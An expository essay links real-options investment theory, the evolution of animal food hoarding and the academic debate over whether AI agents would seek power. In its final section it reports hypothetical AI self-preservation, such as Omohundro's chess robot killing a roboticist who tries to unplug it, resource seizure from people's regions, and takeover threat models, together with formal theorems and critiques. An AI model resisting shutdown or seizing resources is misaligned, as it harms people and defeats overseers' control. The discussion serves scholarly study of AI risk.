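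Uncertainty about prices also gives a firm no reason to wait if it can undo the investment. Suppose the widget maker could sell its factory back next year for the full 1,600. Building now and selling the factory if the widget price falls has an expected value of 827, compared with 773 for waiting. The difference of about 55 is this year's 200 of revenue minus the 145 it costs to tie up 1,600 for a year. Davis and Cairns found the same in a version of Brennan and Schwartz's model: when investment is completely reversible, the firm should operate whenever its current revenue covers the current cost of its capital, and uncertainty about future prices does not affect the timing.

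Complete reversibility is rare, though. Pindyck gives the example of a steel plant, which can only make steel. Its owner could sell it to another steel company, but would want to sell just when demand for steel is low and the plant is worth little to anyone. Even office equipment and trucks, which any industry can use, sell for much less than they cost new. Davis and Cairns also found that slightly irreversible investments behave much more like irreversible ones than like reversible ones. In the factory example, the firm should wait if the resale price is below 1,480, a loss of only 7.5 per cent.

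Competitors are probably the most common reason not to wait. A 22 per cent chance that a rival will build first and take the whole market for widgets is enough to make waiting no better than building now. McDonald and Siegel allowed for rivals in two ways. In the first, the project's value tends to fall as other firms enter. With an interest rate of 2 per cent, a volatility of about 14 per cent and no expected change in value, an option on a project worth its cost is worth 25 cents per dollar of cost. If the value is expected to fall by 5 per cent a year, the option is worth only 6.3 cents, and the threshold for investing drops from 2 to about 1.2 times the cost. In the second, a better product may appear at any moment and make the project worthless. In their model, a greater chance of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate.

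Both versions treat the arrival of rivals as an external event and don't model the rivals' decisions. Steven Grenadier (2002) modelled several firms that each choose when to invest while taking account of the others. He concluded that competition rapidly erodes the value of waiting, so with many firms, investment happens close to the point where net present value is zero.

This supports the usual rule less than it seems to, given a result that John Leahy had published in 1993. He found that in an industry with many small firms, each should enter at the same price as a firm that ignores future entry. New entrants keep the price from rising much further, which reduces both what a firm can gain by waiting and what a factory is worth today, and the two effects cancel. When β is 2, for example, a factory would be worth twice its cost at the entry price if the price could keep rising freely. Because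 entry holds the price down, the factory is worth only its cost. So net present value is zero when firms invest, as in Grenadier's model, but only if the analyst has allowed for the entry of others. An analyst who forgets this will think that the firms are waiting for a large surplus.

The effect of uncertainty on investment also depends on whether it concerns the whole industry or a single firm. If demand rises for a whole industry, new firms enter and compete the gains away, while a fall in demand leaves existing firms with factories they cannot sell. If one firm finds a cheaper method, other firms cannot get the same gain by entering the industry. *Uncertainty, Investment, and Industry Evolution* (Caballero and Pindyck, 1992) therefore distinguishes industry-wide from firm-specific uncertainty in its model of a competitive industry.

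### Evidence from firms

Pindyck pointed to oil companies in the mid-1980s, when the price of oil fell and its future became more uncertain. The companies paid more than ever for offshore leases, which give the right to drill, yet they spent less on developing their fields and produced less oil. Option theory predicts this combination, since uncertainty makes options more valuable and also makes firms slower to use them. The lower oil price alone would explain the fall in development but not the higher lease prices, so the lease prices are the more interesting evidence. However, this is one episode without a comparison group.

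Ryan Kellogg's 2014 study of oil drilling in Texas separated the two influences better. He inferred the market's expectation of oil price volatility from the prices of traded oil options, and estimated its effect on drilling separately from that of the oil price. Companies drilled less when expected volatility rose, and by about as much as they should under the theory.

Laarni Bulan, Christopher Mayer and Tsur Somerville (2009) examined 1,214 condominium developments in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. When the volatility of returns rose by one standard deviation, the chance that a developer would start building fell by 13 per cent, about as much as it would after a 9 per cent drop in prices. Dislike of risk could also make developers hesitate. But project-specific risks no longer delayed building when more potential competitors were nearby, as one would expect if the developers had been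 protecting an option that rivals could take from them.

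## Food hoarding in evolutionary biology

Many animals store food when it is plentiful and eat it when it is scarce. Biologists call this *hoarding*. Body fat also stores energy, but it counts as a reserve rather than a hoard. *The effect of dominance on food hoarding* (Brodin, Lundborg and Clark, 2001) cites estimates that small birds such as the willow tit hide 40,000 to 80,000 items in an autumn, and that stored food makes up 25 to 85 per cent of the willow tit's winter diet. Some animals keep their food in a single larder, which they can guard. Others, called *scatter-hoarders*, hide one or a few items in each of many unguarded caches.

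Biologists have calculated when hoarding food benefits an animal, partly with methods borrowed from economics. Unlike the Vancouver developers, who could think about whether to wait, a willow tit presumably stores seeds without understanding that winter is coming. Storing a seed is also not quite the same as keeping a choice open.

### How selection can favour hoarding

Suppose some tits inherit a stronger tendency than others to hide food that they don't need at once. If this makes them more likely to survive the winter, they will leave more offspring, who inherit the tendency, and it will become more common with each generation without any bird having to foresee anything. Simulated birds that hoard only when they have surplus food, and otherwise respond to their own fat reserves, hide and retrieve food over short periods in much the same pattern as real birds do in winter. The biologist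 works out which behaviour would leave the most descendants, but the birds need only a rule that comes close to it.

The calculation is harder when the success of a behaviour depends on what other animals do. A hidden seed, for example, is worth less in a flock where many birds steal. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy* for such cases in 1973. A behaviour is evolutionarily stable if, once the whole population has it, a few individuals that behave differently would leave fewer descendants, so their behaviour could not spread. A behaviour can be good for the group without being stable. A flock in which every bird stores food may survive better than one in which none does, but storing is still unstable if a bird that only steals can leave more descendants than the birds that store.

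### The problem of theft

In a 1978 paper, Malte Andersson and John Krebs applied this reasoning to hoarding and concluded that it can evolve only if the hoarder is sufficiently more likely than other animals to recover what it has stored. Brodin (2010), in *The history of scatter hoarding studies*, dates the modern study of hoarding from their paper.

A simple version of the argument needs four quantities. Let V be what a stored item is worth to the animal that eats it, and C the cost of storing it. The hoarder recovers the item with probability p, and each of its companions finds it with probability q. Storing the item then gives the hoarder pV − C and each companion qV, so the hoarder does better than its companions only if

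(p − q)V > C.

If the chances are equal, the left side is zero, and the hoarder falls behind by the amount it loses in storing the food, however valuable the food is. Suppose an item is worth 10, the hoarder loses 1 by storing it, and one of the group's ten members always finds it.

| Hoarder's chance of finding the item, compared with each companion's | Hoarder's net gain | Each companion's gain |
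|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1 |
| 2 times | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 4 times | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| 6 times | 3.00 | 0.67 |

If all the animals are equally likely to find the item, the hoarder breaks even on average, while each thief gains 1 without the cost of hoarding. The hoarder does better than the thieves once it is more than about 2.11 times as likely as each of them to find the item. A higher cost or a less valuable item would raise this threshold.

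Animals that live alone and defend a territory can probably meet the condition fairly easily. So can animals that keep a larder, since the owner usually guards it fiercely, according to *Cache Pilfering Risks Vary With Seed Species and Pilferers*. The condition is harder to meet for scatter-hoarders that live in groups.

Smulders (1998), in *A game theoretical model of the evolution of food hoarding*, found that even in groups, hoarders could spread without any special means of finding the food they had stored, if winters were severe enough. The apparent conflict with Andersson and Krebs comes from comparing the hoarder with different birds. Suppose a hard winter makes the item in the example worth 30 instead of 10. If every bird in the flock is equally likely to find it, the hoarder gains 2 and each companion gains 3, so the hoarder still does worst in its own flock. But if hoarders are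 rare, most of the birds that don't hoard live in flocks where nobody has stored anything, and they gain nothing. The hoarder does better than these birds if pV > C, so hoarding can begin to spread through a population made up of many flocks. A severe winter makes this condition easier to meet by raising V, and a small flock does so by raising p.

Smulders also found that small groups and separate feeding areas help keep thieves from displacing hoarders. Brodin and colleagues described the outcome as a stable mixture of hoarders and thieves, but doubted that hoarding without a recovery advantage was realistic, because real flocks have a dominance ranking.

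### Dominant birds that steal

In a winter flock of tits, a dominant bird can take food from a subordinate but not the other way round. In some species it also keeps the subordinate out of the best parts of the trees. Brodin and colleagues modelled one dominant and one subordinate bird, each with its own feeding area, over a winter of 100 days. In autumn each bird decides how much to store. In winter the dominant first feeds in the subordinate's area, before the food there runs down, and then returns to its own.

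The subordinate's best choice has a simple formula if the dominant finds the hidden food as easily as its owner does. Write h for the number of items the subordinate stores and h₀ for the number it could find in its area without storing any. Storing exposes it to predators and uses energy, which multiplies its chance of survival by e^(−kh), where k is the cost per item. If the subordinate ends up eating a share s of all the food in its area, and survival otherwise rises in proportion to food eaten, its fitness is proportional to

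s(h₀ + h)e^(−kh).

Setting the derivative with respect to h equal to zero gives

h = 1/k − h₀.

With k at 0.000025 and h₀ at 10,000, this is 40,000 − 10,000, or 30,000 items. The share s has dropped out, so the subordinate should store the same amount however long the dominant spends stealing from it. Theft lowers both the return on every item and what the bird has to lose by taking risks, and in this model the two effects cancel. Brodin and colleagues found the result somewhat surprising and attributed it to their assumption that fitness is proportional to food.

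On the same assumptions, the dominant should store nothing and live partly on what the subordinate has hidden. But Brodin and colleagues knew of no species in which high-ranking animals don't store food, and they took this as a sign that real hoarders have an advantage in recovering their own items. They then let the subordinate recover four of its own items for every one the dominant took. In the new equilibrium, the subordinate stores 31,615 items and the dominant 22,943, and the dominant spends about 21 days in the subordinate's area and 79 in its own.

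These numbers depend heavily on how much storing food raises a bird's risk of dying, which nobody knows well. The value of k in the model implies that storing 20,000 to 30,000 items would by itself kill 40 to 50 per cent of the birds, a death rate that willow tits suffer only in severe winters. The ratio between the two hoards is more reliable, because an error in this risk affects both. The dominant should store almost as much as the subordinate if the birds have only stored food to eat in winter, and nothing if each area holds more than about 18,250 other food items.

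The effect of a harsh winter on the dominant also depends on whether harsh winters are usual. Where harsh winters are usual, the dominant should store more in autumn and later spend more time in its own area. After an unexpectedly bad start to the winter, it is too late to store more, so the dominant should spend longer stealing.

The early evidence on rank was mixed. In 1996, Lahti and Rytkönen found that subordinate willow tits stored more than dominant ones while foraging naturally, but two years later Lahti and other colleagues found the opposite at feeders available only briefly. A later field experiment on willow tits, designed to test the model, supported it on three points: the birds hoarded more as conditions got worse, subordinates stored at a higher rate, and dominants increased their hoarding by a larger proportion. The experiment did not settle how many items a bird should store,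 but the paper presenting the model had put little weight on those figures.

### How much of its food a hoarder recovers

Researchers have measured the recovery advantage in willow tits and Siberian jays by giving the birds radioactively labelled food and tracing it in their feathers. Hoarders recovered five to seven times as much of the food they had stored as thieves did. In the ten-member example, an advantage of this size would put the hoarder far ahead.

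Much of the advantage comes from memory. Sherry (1989), in *Food Storing in the Paridae*, reviewed experiments on tits and chickadees, which can make hundreds or thousands of caches in a day, and concluded that they find their food mainly by remembering where they put it. Brodin and colleagues add that birds may hoard in areas that others don't use, or prefer different kinds of hiding place.

Rodents do less well. Zwolak, Clement and colleagues (2021), in *Mast seeding promotes evolution of scatter-hoarding*, report that in most studies of rodents, an owner was only two to four times as likely to find its cache as an animal that did not know the cache's location. In the example, a twofold advantage would not quite be enough.

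Theft can also be very common. *Reciprocal pilferage and the evolution of food-hoarding behavior* (Vander Wall and Jenkins, 2003), a literature survey, found that thieves often take between 2 and 30 per cent of the stored food each day. A hoard losing 2 per cent a day would have 13 per cent left after 100 days, and one losing 30 per cent a day would have less than 3 per cent left after ten. When experimenters hid seeds the way marsh tits do, 28 to 62 per cent disappeared within a day, depending on how closely they spaced the seeds. Artificial caches may exaggerate the problem, however, because no bird chose the hiding places. Brodin and colleagues say that scatter-hoarding birds with large winter territories normally lose very little.

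Vander Wall and Jenkins proposed that hoarding can persist under heavy theft if every animal in an area both stores and steals. The caches then work as a shared supply, although each animal acts only for itself. They did not think the thieves were usually relatives, whose survival would help pass on the hoarder's genes. Acorn woodpeckers and beavers are among the few exceptions. If Vander Wall and Jenkins are right, animals should put their effort into stealing rather than preventing theft. Zwolak and colleagues point out that some animals do take measures against thieves that require considerable effort, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

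Zwolak and colleagues suggested another way a small recovery advantage could be enough. Beeches and many other trees produce very large seed crops in some years, called *mast years*, and much smaller ones in between. In their model, based mostly on yellow-necked mice and European beech, each mouse eats the seeds it gathers in autumn up to some threshold and caches the rest. The researchers looked for an evolutionarily stable threshold by checking whether a few mutants with a different threshold could increase in number.

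They found that large, infrequent crops favour caching for two reasons. Many mice die or fail to breed in the lean years, so there are fewer thieves when the next large crop comes. Each mouse also has more seeds than it can use well at once. With the model's figures, eating 341 seeds in autumn lets a mouse produce 2.75 young on average, but eating another 341 adds only 0.92. The mouse therefore gives up little by saving the second batch for winter, when food will be scarcer.

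Evening out the food supply also helps because growth multiplies from season to season. A family of mice that quadruples in autumn and shrinks to a quarter of that size in winter ends up no larger than it began. One that doubles in autumn and stays the same size in winter ends up twice as large, even though its average growth factor is lower (1.5 compared with 2.125). In the model, caching evolved when the crops varied enough, even if owners had little advantage in finding their own seeds.

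In the standard version of the model, a mouse has only a 36 per cent chance of surviving each four-month season, and it benefits from cached food only if it lives to eat it. Better survival in autumn therefore favours caching, but better survival in winter discourages it, because it leaves more thieves and more competition for the next large crop.

Trees that rely on scatter-hoarders to spread their seeds tend to have more variable crops than trees that rely on fruit-eating animals, as expected if variable crops encourage caching. But large, irregular crops also help trees by providing more seeds than animals can eat, so this pattern is fairly weak evidence for the model.

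Studies of the benefits of hoarding in the wild are easier to interpret. *Fitness consequences of hoarding behaviour in the Eurasian red squirrel* (1995) reports that squirrels that recovered many stored seeds gained weight and were more likely to survive the spring breeding season. Those that spent more time recovering food lived longer, and the females tended to wean more young. But a healthy squirrel might both live longer and find more seeds, so the comparison may overstate the benefit of hoarding. An experiment on nuthatches avoids this problem. Birds that researchers allowed to store seeds in autumn regrew plucked tail feathers faster than control birds, and their new feathers were longer, which is a sign of better nutrition. The nuthatches also saved their stored seeds for cold weather.

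### How often hoarding evolved

Vander Wall's *Food Hoarding in Animals* describes hoarding in mammals, birds and arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders). The last common ancestor of birds and insects lived in the sea more than 500 million years ago, and most of its living descendants do not hoard. Today's hoarders are very unlikely to have all inherited the behaviour from that animal, so hoarding must have evolved separately several times.

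The exact number of separate origins is much harder to establish. Counting the species that hoard would greatly overestimate it, because close relatives that both hoard, such as the willow tit and the crested tit, may have inherited the habit from a single ancestor. A group of species can also lose the habit and later evolve it again. To tell these cases apart, biologists have to place hoarding and non-hoarding species on a family tree and work out where the changes probably happened.

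### Why birds do not carry as much fat as they can

A bird could avoid theft by eating its food at once and storing the energy as fat. *Why hoard?* (McNamara, Houston and Krebs, 1990) examines why tits hoard food instead. Part of the answer is that fat makes a bird heavier. A heavier bird uses more energy, so it has to spend more time looking for food, often where predators can see it. It is also slower to escape when one attacks. *Internal energy storage* (Brodin, 2019) explains that flying animals have a particular need to regulate their reserves closely.

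Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, describes the choice of how much fat to carry as a trade-off between starving and being too slow to escape predators. Suppose a little extra fat would reduce a bird's risk of starving this winter from 8 to 3 per cent but raise its risk of being killed by a hawk from 2 to 3 per cent. Its total risk would fall from 10 to 6 per cent, so it should put on the fat. If the same amount again would reduce the risk of starving only to 2 per cent and raise the risk from hawks to 6 per cent, the total would rise to 8 per cent, so the bird should not add more. Models predict that small birds should carry more fat when nights are longer, temperatures lower or food less predictable, because each of these increases the risk of starving.

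Stored food adds no weight to a bird, so a bird with a hoard can be thinner. Brodin argued that it should also stay lean for most of the day and fatten quickly from its caches in the late afternoon, since it needs the fat mainly to survive the night. His title suggests that real hoarding birds had not followed this pattern, and he used a more detailed model to look for the reason. There is better evidence for the general trade-off between starvation and predation than for this prediction about timing.

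Rank affects fat much as it affects hoarding. Ekman and Lilliendahl found in 1993 that subordinate willow tits carried larger fat reserves than dominant ones. Other birds cannot steal fat, but a dominant bird can push others away from food whenever the flock finds some. Its food supply is more reliable, so it has less need to carry a reserve.

The limit on a hoard comes from different costs. In Brodin and colleagues' model, a subordinate should store nothing if its area holds more than 40,000 items of other food. If the cost of storing were a hundred times lower, it should store more than 3 million items by the same formula. Brodin and colleagues thought a bird would run out of time long before storing that many. The largest estimate they cite, for willow and Siberian tits in northern Russia, is 150,000 to 170,000 spruce seeds.

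## The argument that AI systems would acquire resources, and the theorems that followed

A willow tit stores seeds because birds that did so in the past left more descendants. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro argued that even without an evolutionary history, a chess robot would acquire resources because it could work out that they would help it win. Philosophers and computer scientists have since generalised this argument, tried to prove parts of it, and disputed what the proofs imply about real machines.

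### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, restated the argument for a robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. One can set it out in four premises:

1. The robot has a utility function and always takes the action with the highest expected utility.
2. Most goals require matter, energy, money or computing power, and having more of these usually makes a better outcome possible.
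3. The robot can get more of them for less than they are worth to it.
4. Nothing in its utility function counts against the ways of getting them.

The robot will therefore try to get more resources. Computing power would let it search through more moves, and money would buy chess books and tutors. Since its goal gives no weight to property or human life, Omohundro expected it to break into computers, rob banks, and kill a roboticist who kept trying to unplug it. It would also prefer to get resources early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from taking them. He called such tendencies *drives*, meaning that a system acts on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. In a mathematical example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine turns the whole planet into computers to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

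The second premise is close to the monotonicity of the maximum, provided the robot can ignore any resources it doesn't need. Omohundro leaves the third premise unstated, and many of the objections concern it. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent that only wants to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, so collecting resources first would delay it. Omohundro did not think the fourth premise had to be true. He recommended giving machines cooperative goals and creating laws and enforcement to restrain them.

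### From what is useful to what agents pursue

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the argument into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He listed several things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations": staying in existence, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, and getting better technology and more resources. He concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He combined this thesis with the claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so nobody could count on an intelligent machine having kind ones.

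Bostrom inferred what agents will do from what would be useful to them. Gallow objects to this step, and so does Thorstad (2026) in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money and he might well fail. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want some money but very few want to rule the world, so showing that agents would seek some power is not enough to show that AI will cause a catastrophe. That argument has to show that many agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

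Gallow reports the common reply that getting resources would cost a superintelligent machine much less than it costs people. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply relies on an assumption about the machine's desires. His answer seems right for costs such as harm to others, but it is less convincing for time and energy, because a more capable agent would need less of both to get the same resources, almost whatever it wanted.

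A defender of the catastrophic claim can also argue that machines will lack the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing banks. Developers often reward a system for something slightly different from what they want, and systems sometimes learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks they rarely go far enough to support the catastrophic claim, because language models understand instructions much better than these simple agents did. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system's answer to a hypothetical question may differ from what it does when pursuing a goal.

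### Taking resources from a region nobody values

Some critics accepted that machines would want resources but doubted that this would harm people. Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are themselves useful for most goals, so intelligent machines would have to become ethical. Frank Tipler wrote in 2015 that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to examine such claims.

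The model divides the universe into regions. At each step the agent chooses an action for every region and shares its resources among them. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and these actions may use up resources or produce new ones. A resource can be energy, a machine or a technique. The agent knows in advance what every action will do. It assigns a value to the final state of each region, adds up the values, and follows the plan with the highest total.

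Now suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region, where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for that region a *cheap lunch* if every step gives back whatever it used and at least one step produces something new. (Their example, solar panels, fits only loosely because panels use energy before they return it.) If the agent can carry out a cheap lunch with resources that one of its best plans leaves idle, then at least one best plan extracts resources from that region. The proof is that adding the cheap lunch to the old plan makes nothing the agent values worse.

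An equally good plan might still leave the people alone. A further theorem shows that every best plan extracts something if the extracted resources would let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. The same holds if the agent cares a little about the people's region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than any loss of utility from changing that region. For example, if the state of the region can change the agent's utility by at most 5, and the region's resources would add 8 elsewhere, the agent will extract them. If they would add only 3, the theorem doesn't apply.

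Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can spend a unit to change another bit from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent's region starts with four 0s, the people's region also has four bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its own region. If it left the people alone, it would have to burn two of its own bits to change the other two, and would finish with two 1s. If it burned all the people's bits instead, it would finish with four. An agent that also wanted 1s in the people's region would be little better for them, because it would set some of their bits to 1 and burn the rest, whatever pattern they preferred.

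In this model, the agent trades with people only when trade brings in more resources than taking. The abundance Tipler described doesn't protect people either, because an agent that mines the asteroid belt can still gain by stripping the Earth as well, unless doing so uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubted that it would, since sunlight alone delivers about 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land.

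In the model, taking resources has few drawbacks for the agent, partly by assumption. Resources never burden the agent the way fat burdens a bird, and the people in the region can resist only if the modeller has built their resistance into the effects of the agent's actions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems are not difficult and will seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. They also say the model doesn't show when a machine with limited knowledge would start to behave this way.

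### Counting reward functions

The theorems about regions take a utility function as given. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what one can predict about an agent from its environment without knowing what it wants. They used a *Markov decision process*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, a method of training systems by rewarding them. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action leads to a next state, which may depend on chance. Every state carries a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much total reward as possible. The model multiplies each reward by a number γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Turner and colleagues removed the rewards, which leaves a map of where the agent can go, and compared how many ways of assigning rewards make each action the best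 one.

A robot is at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down and stays in state A for ever. If it goes right, it enters a room where it can settle in either state B or state C. The robot is assumed to be patient, so only the state it ends up in matters. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. A has the highest reward in two of them, so the robot should go left in those two and right in the other four.

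The general proof needs no particular numbers. If an assignment of rewards makes left better, swapping the rewards of A and B makes right better, because the robot can now get on the right what it could previously get only on the left. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour right as favour left. The formal theorem requires the right branch to contain a copy of everything the agent could do on the left, with the states relabelled. It also requires that the agent have no other way of reaching those states. "Most" reward functions means at least half of the rearrangements of any given set of rewards, excluding ties.

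The share of rearrangements that favour shutdown shrinks as the number of alternatives grows. If the robot could settle in 99 other states, all with different rewards, only one rearrangement in a hundred would favour shutting down. Turner and colleagues use the example of Pac-Man, a video game in which a player caught by a ghost is stuck on a "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although very few of them resemble the game's normal score.

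Turner and colleagues also define a measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve. They call it POWER:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest discounted total the agent can collect starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives that reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A reward of 1 at every later step has a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction brings it back to 1.

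### What one more option is worth

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The POWER of a dead end is then 1/2, the average of a single reward. If the agent can move at once from a state to any of n others and stay there, the first state's POWER is the average of the highest of n rewards. The probability that all n are below x is xⁿ, so the highest exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ. The average is the area under 1 − xⁿ between 0 and 1, which is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1).

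| Outcomes to choose from | Average best reward | Gain from the last one added | Chance that the last one added is the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | | |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 1 in 2 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 1 in 3 |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 1 in 4 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100 |

Each added option is worth less than the one before. An agent that can already choose among ten outcomes would gain, on average, at most 0.091 from access to every other possible outcome.

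The last column raises another problem for the idea that most agents would give something up to get more options. An agent knows what it wants, even if an observer does not. Of agents that already have nine outcomes to choose from, only one in ten would prefer a tenth to all of them. The others would gain nothing from it and would decline it if they had to give up anything in return. Most agents turn right at the fork because the two branches lead to different places and they have to give up one of them. This doesn't imply that most agents would make an effort to add to the options they have.

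The figures also depend on how the rewards vary, and an agent gains much more from extra options when few outcomes are valuable to it. If each outcome has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless, going from ten outcomes to a hundred raises the average best reward from about 0.10 to 0.63, compared with a rise from 0.91 to 0.99 when rewards are uniform.

Agents also do not always head for the state with more POWER. Suppose a patient agent can go north to A or north-east to B. From A it can stay or move on to B, and from B it can stay or move on to C. North offers three places to settle and has a POWER of 3/4, while north-east offers two and has a POWER of 2/3. But B or C is the best place under two thirds of reward functions, and the agent should then go north-east and skip A. Turner and colleagues use a case with these values to show that it is not true by definition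 that the best policy seeks POWER.

Turner and colleagues caution that POWER counts everything an agent could do, including things it doesn't know how to do, such as choosing the winning lottery ticket. They also note that systems that learn rarely find the best policy and, in most real tasks, cannot observe everything that matters. They conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but the theorems don't show this.

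### What random goals can show

Gallow also asked what an agent would do if its desires were unknown and treated as a random draw. He found that in a single decision between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. This doesn't contradict the symmetry theorem, because neither option leads to any further choice.

With three or more options, agents become more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Suppose two options each lead to a known outcome, and a third leads to one of two other outcomes on a coin toss. The agent's value for the coin toss is the average of its desires for those two outcomes, so it is less likely to be very high or very low. If the desires follow a normal distribution, each known outcome is the agent's favourite about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent.

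Later choices produce another bias. Suppose the agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, may take only one, and can commit to a plan in advance. Nine of the ten possible plans begin by waiting, so an agent with random desires has a 90 per cent chance of waiting on the first day. Gallow therefore agrees that random agents tend to keep choices open, and he finds that in many simple cases they also tend to preserve their desires. He finds no such tendency towards survival, resources or technology as such. A highly disruptive machine might leave less to chance by ending its existence than by continuing it. He concludes that these biases give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligent machines would cause a catastrophe by default.

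Thorstad objects that the symmetry theorem's count depends on how the modeller draws the map. He replaces the robot's single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland, where the robot harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room on the right still has two, the same argument implies that 98 per cent of the rearrangements favour Dreamland. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would see the 98 states as much the same, but then the states on the other branch might also be much the same to it, and we could no longer learn much from the number of states. Anyone who relies on the count needs a reason to think that the states on the map match differences an AI would care about. A world with a working machine in it can plausibly vary in more such ways than one where the machine is off, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

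He also doubts that rearranging an agent's values tells us how it will behave. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. If training makes some values much more likely than others, counting every rearrangement equally misjudges how likely each behavior is. Turner and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find rewards that don't encourage seeking power in harmful ways.

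Thorstad adds that even if an agent does seek POWER, it may be putting itself in a better position to help people or to drink green tea. Keeping its options open might also give it a reason not to disempower people. He cites a later version of Gallow's argument, in which disempowering humans could remove options because the agent would have fewer other agents to interact with.

Turner has since defended a view close to Thorstad's on one point. Some writers on AI risk say that the danger comes from the space of possible plans and not from an AI's psychology. They say most plans that would achieve something extremely difficult, such as copying a human brain into a computer, would also kill everyone. Turner replies that "most plans" has no meaning until one specifies how likely each plan is to come up, which depends on the AI. The world determines which plans would work and how much success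 an AI gives up by considering only safe ones. Whether the AI accepts that loss depends on its psychology, by which he means anything that affects how it computes its next action. He thinks predictions based on the proportion of goals that favour power also need such assumptions.

One can answer that proportions sometimes predict well even when the process matters in principle. If someone closes a door between two equal containers of gas, almost no arrangement of the molecules leaves 55 per cent of them on one side. A device that tracked every molecule could produce such an arrangement, but we can predict what will happen with an ordinary door without ruling out the device. It isn't clear whether AI training resembles the ordinary door or the device, and the question is partly empirical.

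### Tarsney's qualified defence

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the claim that most agents would seek power. His agent makes a series of choices, with chance events in between, until it reaches a final outcome, rather than collecting rewards step by step. At any point it can bring about certain *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes), and it has more power if it can bring about a wider range of them. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utility function is drawn at random. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function in advance, and give zero probability to indifference between all outcomes.

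If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent that breaks ties at random is more likely to choose it. Many agents may be indifferent, as in the table above. But if the wider position lets the agent improve on each of the old lotteries in every direction, the agent is practically certain to prefer it. For example, suppose an agent can give whichever of three outcomes it likes best a 60 per cent chance, with the rest split equally between the other two, and more computing power would raise this to 70 per cent. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others would gain. All-purpose resources such as money and energy might work in the same way, though Tarsney says this takes quite a bit of idealisation. This argument is closer to Omohundro's than counting options is, because Omohundro's resources help with the goal the agent already has.

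Survival also fits the framework, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, and a surviving agent could probably bring about much the same one by doing nothing. Information fits too, as one would expect from Good's theorem, because learning something for free never removes a lottery.

Gallow had warned that such results can be trivial. If power means an ability to pursue your ends, and having it has no drawbacks, then of course it is useful, but the same is true of birthday candles. Tarsney replies that his theorems also imply that an agent that strictly prefers one position to another will accept some chance of a bad outcome to reach it. If the agent with the 60 per cent chance cares only about its favourite outcome, it should accept up to a one-in-seven risk of losing everything to try to reach 70 per cent.

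Most real choices, however, open some possibilities and close others, so neither position's options include all of the other's. Turner and colleagues dealt with this by relabelling the states. Tarsney shows that if one set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of another set plus other lotteries, a random agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely. He then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

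His proof compares two positions, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, giving it a 3 in 12 chance. The table shows how likely an agent is to be satisfied.

| | Can rule out one outcome | Can triple the odds of one outcome |
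|---|---|---|
| Agent satisfied by nine of the ten outcomes | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Agent satisfied by only one of them | 0.11 | 0.25 |

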